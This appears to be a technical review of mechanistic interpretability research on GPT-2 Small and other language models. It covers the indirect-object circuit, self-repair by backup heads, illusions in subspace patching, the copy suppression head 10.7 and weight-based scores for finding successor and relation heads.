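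The copy score resembles the count that Elhage and colleagues suggested for attention-only models, but it covers only names and uses effective embeddings instead of raw ones. The score depends partly on activations, because step 1 runs the model's first layer, where attention may already have mixed in information from earlier words. By the time a name reaches layer 9, eight more layers have added to its vector. The test assumes that the vector still represents the name in much the same form. On the templates, the correlation between attention and output supports that assumption.

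Unlike patching on 15 templates alone, the score gives a reason to expect copying outside those templates. W_OV is the same in every text, so full attention to "Mary" should raise the logit of "Mary" in a court report as well as in a sentence about a store, as long as the vector at that position is similar.

The copy score doesn't show that these heads copy only names, since Wang and colleagues tested only names. It also doesn't measure when a head attends to a name. A head with a perfect copy score that always attended to John would give the wrong answer on every prompt.

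### How the name movers find the right name

Wang and colleagues used further patching to study what determines where the name movers attend. They looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, because the indirect object's key comes from early in the text, before anything marks it as the answer. They found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first mention of the subject and less to the indirect object. They therefore named the four heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for subject.

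The S-inhibition heads act at the last token of the prompt and give about half their attention to the second mention of the subject. This fits Nanda's finding that information moves between these two positions across layers 7 and 8.

Two signals could tell the name movers to avoid "John". One identifies the name itself, and the other gives the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. For example, swapping the order of the first two names inverts the position signal but leaves the name signal unchanged. Inverting only the position signal moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the subject. Inverting only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. A simple sum fits all six combinations that they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

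logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Here each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and the name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name.

The position signal comes from earlier heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from a repeated token to its previous occurrence, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the subject's first mention. A researcher who knew only that induction heads copy repeated text would miss this use.

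Wang and colleagues didn't have time for the corresponding weight checks. They wanted to test whether the QK matrices of heads 0.1 and 3.0 match tokens with themselves, and to apply Elhage and colleagues' analysis to the induction heads. Most of the claims about attention in the published circuit, which has 26 heads in seven classes, are based on runs of the model.

### Channels between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) asked whether the weights contain the connection between S-inhibition heads and name movers. They first tried the composition score but found it too noisy to use, since pairs of heads that patching had already linked did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

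They then split each head into simpler parts with the singular value decomposition. An OV matrix in GPT-2 Small has 768 rows and columns but passes everything through 64 dimensions, so it equals a sum of 64 terms:

W_OV = sum over k of s_k · u_k v_k^T

Each term multiplies the input's component along one direction, v_k, by s_k and outputs the result along another direction, u_k. The u_k are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v_k.

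A little algebra shows why the split helps. With one term in place of the whole OV matrix, s_k cancels, and the composition score with a later head's queries becomes

c_k = ‖W_QK^T u_k‖ / ‖W_QK‖

This measures only how strongly the later head's queries read the direction u_k. The square of the original score is the average of all 64 values of c_k², weighted by s_k². Suppose all 64 values of s_k are equal, and c_k is 0.6 for one term and 0.1 for the other 63. The whole head then scores only 0.12, because the average includes so many weak connections along with the strong one.

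In the trained model, Merullo and colleagues found outliers of this kind. In head 8.6's connection to name mover 9.9, one of head 8.6's terms scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant terms. The duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two terms. They found no such outliers between previous-token head 4.11 and the keys of induction head 5.5, even though K-composition had been the only connection visible in the small attention-only model.

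A high score shows that one head can write where another reads, but not that the model uses the connection. To test whether it does, Merullo and colleagues set single terms to zero and ran the edited model on the John-and-Mary prompts. They measured head 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the subject's first mention. Removing the highest-scoring term from a single S-inhibition head usually cut this difference by 7% to 14%, although removing it from head 7.3 alone had little effect.

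Keeping only the highest-scoring term in each S-inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the term with the largest s_k reduced it to 0.04. Comparing a head's weights with the later head's weights therefore identified the term that mattered here, while choosing the largest s_k did not.

Interventions also showed what the signal means. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with one of its write directions, multiplied by a number they chose. A large number in one direction made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and a large number in the other made it avoid the second. The replacement contained no information from the prompt, so the direction must carry a name's position rather than its identity.

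Merullo and colleagues relied heavily on the known circuit. They also used the method to look for new heads, and it identified 8.3, which connects strongly to 9.9 and has no role in the published circuit. On a stricter copy test that accepts only the top token, 8.3 scored 0% and 9.9 scored 100%, so 8.3 is not another name mover. It attends strongly from "eating" to an earlier "pork" but not from "drinking", which suggests that it picks out plausible continuations. When they added its output direction to the residual stream, the effect on 9.9 was slight on average and inconsistent between examples. The weights helped them find the head, but Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet determine a head's function from its weights.

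### Reading attention from a single run

A weight-based score is the same for every prompt, so it can't show which of a head's 64 directions decide where the head attends in a particular sentence. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, combined the weights with one ordinary run of the model. They decomposed the QK matrix in the same way as above, which turns the attention score from position i to position j into a sum of 64 numbers:

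score_ij = sum over k of σ_k · (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

Here σ_k is the size of the k-th term, and u_k and v_k now come from the QK matrix.

In practice, a few of these numbers are large and positive, and the rest roughly cancel. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest possible set of them whose sum is zero or less, and usually had 20 or fewer left. In one example, nearly all of head 8.6's score of 28.1 came from about six directions. The head used much the same directions across 256 prompts. Franco and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head had written along the remaining directions. Repeating this for the earlier heads maps the circuit without using a corrupted prompt.

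Starting from the three name movers, Franco and Crovella recovered 69% of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but only 52% of the heads in their own map were in the original circuit. The original circuit could be incomplete, so the mismatch doesn't show which map is wrong. As a check, they removed the signals on individual connections. These edits barely changed the residual stream (the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999), but nearly all of them made the model worse at the task. Strengthening the same signals generally made it better.

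Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied the decomposition to MLP layers as well as heads. They gave each direction a multiplier between 0 and 1, then trained the multipliers to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many directions as possible. They conclude that a name mover contains several overlapping subfunctions along different directions. If so, "copies names" summarizes what the head does on this task but doesn't fully describe it.

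Franco and Crovella's rule treated attention scores as if they added up, although the softmax makes the positions compete. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrected this with a method called ACC++. It starts with every combination of an earlier component and a direction, then removes the most influential combinations one at a time, recomputing the softmax each time, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed combinations are the ones that caused the attention. In GPT-2 Small, the average circuit for this task had 85 components and 154 connections, down from 205 and 639 under an earlier version of the method. Most signals used a single direction.

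ACC++ fills the gap left by the copy score, but only for one prompt at a time. It takes fixed directions from the weights and uses the run to determine which of them matter. Its threshold is a heuristic, and it does not trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

### Backup heads

Many heads in the circuit have near-duplicates, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found all at once, replacing each head's output with its average over three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail.

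Other heads had changed their behaviour in ways that compensated for the ablation. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest effects after the ablation and called them backup name mover heads. Four of these already resembled weak name movers before the ablation. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two attended mostly to the subject. The negative name movers also opposed the answer less strongly, and head 10.7 began to favour it slightly.

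The name movers appear hardly to matter if judged by this ablation alone. Path patching from each head to the logits avoids this mistake because it fixes every other head at its original output, so the backups cannot compensate. Researchers now call this general effect self-repair. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a study by McGrath and colleagues in which self-repair hid the importance of components in large language models.

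Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors spare capacity, but they did not test this. Weights could help find candidate backup heads. Ablating other heads does not change a head's OV matrix, so if a backup head copies names, its OV matrix would show this even while the head is inactive. The matrix would not show what makes the head take over.

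Backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. With everything else ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, so this test can't detect missing backups. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared the results. The results were similar for random sets and for whole classes of heads. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets that left a gap of 3.09 between the two logit differences, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

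### A patch that works through a dormant path

Ablation can make an important head look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can make the opposite mistake, when researchers patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. If v is the direction, with length 1, a patch from prompt A into prompt B changes only the part of B's activation that lies along v:

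patched activation = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v

Intervening on a direction can change a model's answer as expected even if the direction does not carry the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network that shows this. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs their weighted sum, with weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore always x, and the signal travels through the third value.

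Now patch along the direction halfway between the first two values, taking the activation from an input x′. The hidden values become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The patch has replaced x with x′ without touching the value that carries the signal. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The patch uses the variation in the disconnected value to switch on the dormant one.

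An MLP layer allows many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, the layer computes 3,072 neuron values, and its output matrix turns them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space therefore have no effect on anything later in the model, and these dimensions can be identified exactly from the weights.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and where Wang and colleagues had found no important contribution. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as much as possible in the intended way. They then did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the patch removes the preference for the correct name, and above 100% it reverses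 it.

| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the rest of it | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one direction in the MLP appears to have a far larger effect than patching the entire layer. Most of that effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, which could not happen if the direction carried the signal in normal use. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used the query weights of the three name movers to determine which part of the direction is read, and removing the rest hardly changes the effect.

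Testing more prompts would not have exposed the problem. Makelov and colleagues evaluated the directions on names, objects, places and templates not used in training, and the MLP direction still worked. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They saw a sign of the problem when they patched the whole layer, and found its cause in the output matrix.

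One objection is that "illusion" is the wrong word. In the tiny network, rotating the hidden values gives an equivalent description in which the "illusory" direction carries the signal, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial there. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Possibly the MLP really does represent position twice, in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because, by their argument, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, the patch shows that the layer could influence the choice of name, although it ordinarily does not, given the −8% result.

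The same worry applies to the directions that Merullo and colleagues patched. They respond by patching the S-inhibition directions between closely matched prompts, which reduced the logit difference by 97.5%. An illusory patch can also have a large effect, so this result is only a partial answer. Their better evidence is that they took the directions from the heads' weights instead of training them to change the output, and that deleting the directions reduced inhibition, whereas deleting a dormant direction should do very little.

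### The circuit on altered prompts

The published circuit suggests a simple rule: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues used this rule to design prompts that should make the model fail. They added a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two names and the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the presence of an extra sentence does not by itself explain the errors.

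The prediction was right about the direction of the change, but the model still preferred the correct name on about three quarters of the confusing prompts. Discarding repeated names cannot alone explain this, because both names were repeated in these prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second mention of the indirect object, but they did not fully understand what the model was doing.

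Even on ordinary prompts for this task, GPT-2 Small's accuracy depends on how researchers define success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. The gap probably arises because Wang and colleagues counted how often the model ranked the correct name above the subject's name, which is an easier test than whether the correct name is the model's first choice among all tokens. They also found that the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%.

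ACC++ shows that the circuit varies within the original templates. Franco and colleagues traced it separately for each prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were. In GPT-2 Small, the prompts split cleanly into those that mention the indirect object first and those that mention the subject first, while the 15 templates made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups followed the wording of the templates instead.

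Head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's circuits, but its queries receive very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the last token, and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the indirect object comes first, it can't be the second item, and the model relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions from examples and another judged them, so they are only suggestive. For 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, a statistical test found that the description fitted better than random text.

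Averaging a circuit over both name orders hides this difference. The copy score is the same for both orders because head 9.9 uses the same OV matrix in each. But the explanation of why 9.9 attends to the correct name depends on the order, and patching on mixed templates had made this look like a single mechanism.

Franco and colleagues also translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. The same components appeared across languages, but some signals between them were language-specific. The circuits again grouped first by name order, then by language.

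Merullo and colleagues used prompts that differ more from the templates, with objects instead of names. Their prompts list several things to buy, then repeat all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing item. The S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated items, and head 9.9 attends to objects in the list, so its role is not limited to names. In ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are also most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition.

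With more than two objects, one direction could not steer 9.9 to each of them. Merullo and colleagues combined one direction from each of three S-inhibition heads and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space made 9.9 attend to different positions in the list. Setting the three signals according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, and the intervention helped less.

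## The copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a negative name mover because, on the John-and-Mary prompts, it attends to a name and lowers that name's logit. While studying induction heads, Olsson and colleagues had found anti-induction heads, which lower the logit of the token that an induction head would raise. Each label describes behaviour on one kind of prompt, and neither explains why a model would have a head that lowers the logit of the right answer.

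McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, replaced both labels with one rule, which they presented as the head's main role across the whole training distribution. The rule has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
2. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
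3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The rule explains both older labels. On the John-and-Mary prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. On repeated random tokens, induction heads predict the next token and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tests. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked first on each.

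### What the head writes

The argument from weights begins with the OV circuit. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, and earlier work had found that later layers often rely more on the first MLP layer's output than on the raw embedding. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested this by deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer and measuring the loss on 3,000 documents. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model does not need the raw embedding after that point.

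They therefore used the effective embedding, written MLP_0(W_E), and computed

W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

These vectors are computed without the first attention layer, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' copy score, so each column of the table depends only on a single token and the model's weights.

If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each diagonal entry should be among the lowest in its column. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the 10 lowest in its column. In a random ranking, this would happen for about 0.02% of tokens. The diagonal entry is in the bottom 5% of its column for 98.86% of tokens, but this is a much looser standard because 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens.

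The exceptions are mostly function words. The tokens that the head suppresses least include "of", "that", "the", "in" and "to". Each of these counts once in the table, like any rare token, but together they make up a large share of ordinary text, so the head's 84.70% share of the vocabulary can't be read as a share of the words in a document. McDougall and colleagues point out that these exceptions are compatible with the rule. An earlier "of" hardly makes another "of" more likely, so a model is unlikely to copy it, which leaves the head little to suppress.

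### Where the head attends

For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues needed a vector to stand for "the model is predicting this token". They chose the token's unembedding vector, which is the direction in the residual stream that the final matrix reads as that token's logit. With effective embeddings as keys, the table is

W_U W_QK MLP_0(W_E)

Each row belongs to a predicted token and each column to a token that the head could attend to. Entries in the same row can be compared because they share a query. The input vectors were all scaled to the same length to imitate layer normalisation. In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry is the largest. So if the residual stream contained only a prediction of "love", hardly any token in the vocabulary would attract more attention than "love" itself.

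The head might simply match similar vectors, as a head that looks for repeated tokens does, since the embedding and unembedding matrices are the same. To test this, McDougall and colleagues built a baseline with effective embeddings on both sides. The median rank of the diagonal entries is 1 in the original table, but in the baseline it is in the 60s or 70s, depending on the version of the embedding. The head therefore matches a prediction to a token much better than it matches a token to itself.

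Results for other heads show that the test can distinguish between roles. Duplicate-token head 3.0 has the reverse pattern, with a median rank of 2 when both sides are effective embeddings and about 1,900 when the query is an unembedding vector. This is also the weight check that Wang and colleagues did not have time to do, though for only one head. For the name movers, the best median rank across all combinations of inputs is 561.

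### Checks on ordinary text

The OV table covers only the direct route from the head to the logits. McDougall and colleagues tested how much this leaves out by ablating different routes on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Removing the direct route raised the average loss by 0.0102, while removing all the indirect routes raised it by 0.0016. Later layers use the head's output, but most of its benefit comes through the direct route. Both effects are small compared with the model's average loss of about 3.03.

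They then collected every case in a sample of this text where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. That token was among the 10 the head suppressed most in 78.24% of these cases, close to the 84.70% in the table.

In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the 10 most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it: a plural, a capitalised form, another form of the same verb, or a version without the leading space. Related tokens have similar vectors, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.52, which McDougall and colleagues consider too low to explain the whole pattern. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better description.

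To test all three steps together, they sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head reduced the loss most. These account for half of its loss-reducing effect. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Before the head acts, one of the model's 10 most likely next tokens already appears in the text. They measured this with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix.
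- That token is one of the two that the head attends to most.
- It is also among the 10 tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

About 80% of the sample passed, but the sample contains only cases where the head helped, and the head harms the prediction almost as often as it improves it. Many heads in the last three layers are also harmful on more than a quarter of tokens, although their average effect is beneficial. A test on all of the text therefore matters more than this one.

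### An ablation that keeps only the mechanism

McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, rather than ablating the whole head, and measured how little the predictions changed. They call this method copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

The head's output at a position D is a sum of terms, one for each token S it can attend to, and CSPA changes these terms in two ways. The QK part uses the logit lens to rank the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts them at D. It keeps the terms for the top 5% and replaces the others with averages. The OV part projects each term onto the unembedding vector of its own token S and keeps the result only if it is negative, so the head can only lower the logit of the token it attends to.

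They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If π is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and π′ the distribution after an ablation,

KL(π ‖ π′) = sum over tokens t of π(t) · log(π(t) / π′(t))

D_CSPA is the average of this over OpenWebText when only copy suppression remains. D_MA is the average when the head's entire direct effect is replaced by its mean. The score is then

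effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

A score of 100% means the predictions do not change, and 0% means that keeping copy suppression is no better than removing the head's direct effect.

| What remains of the head | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Terms for strongly predicted tokens, otherwise unchanged (QK part alone) | 95.2% |
| Negative projections for every token in the text (OV part alone) | 81.1% |
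| Negative projections for strongly predicted tokens (full CSPA) | 76.9% |
| Full CSPA, on the 1% of predictions where removing the head matters most | 88.1% |

The last row shows that the rule works best where the head has the largest effect. Most of the loss in the full test comes from the OV part, which alone leaves 18.9% unexplained, compared with 4.8% for the QK part.

### What the head's queries contain

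The 95.2% does not confirm the QK table, because CSPA filters the attention weights from the real run instead of computing them from the table. The filter is also lenient, keeping 50 tokens in a text of 1,000. A high score shows that the head attends mainly to tokens the model already favours, but the attention could depend on other information that usually accompanies the prediction.

McDougall and colleagues tested this directly by recomputing the attention. For each token T in the text, they kept only the part of the query's input along T's unembedding vector. They did not change the head's OV matrix, so the result is comparable with the 95.2%. This version explained only 25% of the head's effect.

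Many of the failures involved proper nouns and related words. The real head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified one did. McDougall and colleagues therefore let the query also use the unembedding vectors of related tokens, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The score rose to 61% on text that was not used for fitting. But this version has about 100,000 fitted numbers, so it is no longer a prediction from the model's weights.

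McDougall and colleagues also tested the keys, using the two tokens that received the most attention in each of the head's most useful cases. Restricting the key's input to the effective embedding reduced the attention by a median of 0.09, when the average attention to these tokens was only 0.21. On the John-and-Mary prompts, the name movers' output drew the head's attention to "Mary" through both a part parallel to the unembedding vector for "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was slightly more important, and the researchers do not know what it represents.

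The QK table correctly shows where the head would attend if its query contained only a prediction. In a real run, however, the query contains the output of ten layers, and the prediction is only part of what the head uses. This is also why McDougall and colleagues do not claim to explain when the head acts or how strongly.

### A head that reads simpler inputs

Head 1.5 in the same model is a useful comparison because only one layer comes before it. It attends to tokens from the same category as the current token, except copies of that token. From "red", for example, it attends to "blue" and "green". If no related token is available, it attends to the start of the text. Researchers found in 2025 that ablating the position information or the first attention layer made almost no difference to the head. A table of scores between effective embeddings is therefore close to what the head computes.

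They explained the lack of self-attention by splitting W_QK into a symmetric part, W_sym, and a remainder. When the query and key come from the same vector x, the remainder always contributes zero, which leaves

x^T W_sym x = sum over i of λ_i (p_i · x)²

Here λ_i are the eigenvalues of W_sym and p_i its eigenvectors. The squares cannot be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower a token's score with itself. Of the 64 eigenvalues computed, 33 were negative.

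That count alone is weak evidence, since about half would be negative in a random matrix too. Changing the eigenvalues gave better evidence. Setting the negative ones to zero raised the scores between identical tokens, reversing their sign raised them further, and the categories remained after both changes. But this experiment changed only the table of scores. It did not measure how much of the head's effect on ordinary text the explanation accounts for, which CSPA does measure for head 10.7.

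### The unexplained 23.1%

Some of what CSPA discards is probably copy suppression in a broader sense. When the head attends to "prisons" and lowers "prison", the OV part keeps only the effect along the vector for "prisons". The failures of the query test also suggest this. In the version that scored 61%, 57 of 6,000 predictions differed substantially from the model's, and in 39 of these the head had attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues conclude that their projection had missed predictions that the head does suppress, not that the head had a different function in these cases.

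The 76.9% is less impressive than a comparison with zero suggests, because CSPA keeps a large part of what many heads do, whatever their role. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in the last three layers, but many of the others scored above 50% on the QK and OV parts, even though most of them do not suppress copying.

The result also depends on the metric. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Since the square root of 0.231 is about 0.48, the part that CSPA misses is typically about half as large as the head's whole effect on the logits. McDougall and colleagues got a similar result with a measure that involves no squaring, the absolute change in loss on each token, of which CSPA explained 45%. CSPA explained 82% of the average change in loss, where errors in opposite directions cancel. They attribute the 45% mainly to the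 many tokens where the head is not very useful, because the figure rose to 73.3% on the 1% of tokens with the largest changes.

The evidence better supports calling copy suppression the head's main role than its only role. Copy suppression accounts for most of the head's behavior where the head has a large effect, but for less of its many small effects elsewhere. The remainder could be a broader form of the same mechanism, a second function or noise, and CSPA cannot distinguish between these. The 2024 version of the paper no longer opens by claiming that the head has one main role across the training distribution. Its abstract introduces copy suppression as a motif, a pattern that can occur in many heads, although the text still attributes at least 76.9% of head 10.7's role to it.

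### Copy suppression and self-repair

The rule also partly explains why the model still chose the right name when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and subtract less from its logit.

To measure this, McDougall and colleagues recorded how much each later component c contributed to the logit difference before the ablation (x_c) and after it (y_c). The component's share of the self-repair is

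(y_c − x_c) / sum over i of (y_i − x_i)

Together, heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39%. The researchers replaced only the name movers' input to these two heads, using values from a prompt with three different names. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names, as the rule predicts.

Backup heads account for part of the remaining self-repair. The product of a backup head's QK matrix with a name mover's OV matrix partly explains why the backup head takes over when the name mover is ablated. McDougall and colleagues computed this product for 141 names and ranked them by how strongly the later head would attend to each after a name mover copied one of them. The copied name had a median rank of 1 for the two negative heads, but between 136 and 141 for backup heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2. A working name mover therefore makes these backup heads attend less to the name it copies, and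 ablating it removes that effect. The unembedding direction, which matters for the negative heads, had little influence on most of the backup heads.

### Later tests of head 10.7

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examined what GPT-2 Small does when a prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. A typical prompt asks the model to redefine Australia's official language as Indonesian, then asks what Australia's official language is. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied 33% and 37% of the total push against the false answer. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. On these prompts, the two heads appear to promote true answers.

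*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that copy suppression predicts the same result, since the false answer is the one the model would copy from the prompt. If the prompt instead contains a true statement, a head that suppresses falsehoods should not lower the true answer, while a copy suppression head should. The paper found that such heads also suppressed correct facts, which favours copy suppression. Another reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed that the heads in GPT-2 Small that favour the true answer do so by lowering the logit of the false one.

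In these experiments, the rule correctly predicts the direction of the head's effect on new prompts, but the experiments do not repeat the 76.9% measurement. Campregher and colleagues also found that the effect of these heads varies between areas of knowledge, more so in larger models, which a rule based only on predicted tokens does not explain. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* used a sparse autoencoder to split the output of attention layers into learned features, and found some that suppress the prediction of an earlier token. This supports the mechanism without assuming it in advance, but it doesn't show how much of head 10.7's output consists of such features.

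### Copy suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that most reduced the model's prediction of the right name on the John-and-Mary task. They also found copy suppression heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but did not have a mechanistic account of these heads. The heads in Llama-2 had much smaller effects, perhaps because larger models spread a behaviour over more heads.

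Similar weights do not guarantee the same mechanism. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which one head copies tokens and another, with a similar QK circuit, lowers the same tokens. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head does not receive the copying head's prediction as input. It can adjust the copying head's output, but it cannot follow the rule for head 10.7, which requires detecting a prediction and responding to it.

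Why training produces such heads is still uncertain. McDougall and colleagues suggested that they might correct overconfidence or suppress naive copying by earlier heads, and proposed checking whether they form at the same time as the copying heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) later tested Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters on the John-and-Mary task over the course of training. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, partly because some heads copied it. At that stage, the head in the smallest model that later suppressed this name gave it less than 1% of its attention. Putting the corresponding head's final weights into the early version of each model produced 35% to 68% of the improvement seen by the end of training.

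The theory of naive copying predicts this order, but the Pythia head lowers the wrong name, while head 10.7 lowers the right one. Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether both heads follow the same rule.

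## Reading the OV circuits of all heads in six language models

The copy score covers only names, and the tables for head 10.7 describe only one head. But every attention head has an OV table, so researchers can choose a relation between tokens, such as country and capital, and search a whole model's weights for heads that implement it, without finding a circuit first. They can then run the model to check how well the weights predict each head's output.

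### One relation in many models

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that map a token to the next one in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They listed tokens from eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words, ordinal words such as "first", days, months, abbreviations of both, and letters. For each head they computed W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E), the same table of effective embeddings that McDougall and colleagues used for head 10.7. A head is correct on "Monday" if "Tuesday" has a higher logit than any other day in the column for "Monday". The head's successor score is the share of tokens on which it is correct, and a head scoring above one half counts as a successor head.

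Successor heads appear in models with as few as 31 million and as many as 12 billion parameters, including models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next-highest head. GPT-2 Large has no successor head by this definition.

The test is lenient, since "Tuesday" has to outscore only the six other days, not the whole vocabulary. Numbers also make up about two thirds of the list (before counting variants such as a leading space), so a head could pass the test on numbers alone. Gould and colleagues partly address this by reporting scores for each sequence in three models. They also tested Roman numerals, which were not on the list. The best heads in all the Pythia models they tried did well on these, but the best head in the original Llama-7B did not.

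They then ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from its training data and removed the direct effect of head 12.0 on the logits. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also copied earlier tokens, predicted items beyond the next one in a sequence, and completed acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD". Another 28.7% of the reduction fit none of these categories.

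The weights contained a hint of one of these behaviours, since items after the successor score higher in the table than items before it. The acronym behaviour did not show up in the weight-based test because the list of sequences contained no acronyms. A weight-based test of one relation can show that a head implements it, but not that the head does nothing else. Gould and colleagues also collected 64 prompts that continue a numbered list, and head 12.0 had the largest direct effect on the correct token in all of them. This supports succession as a role of the head, though not as its only role.

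### The relation score

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) extended the approach to 20 relations, including facts (country to capital), grammar (verb to past tense), spelling (word to first letter) and translation. They called the method MAPS and applied it to GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

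For each relation they collected pairs of a source token s and a target token t. They then looked up the column for s in a head's OV table and checked whether t was among the k tokens with the highest entries:

relation score = (pairs with t in the top k of the column for s) / (all pairs)

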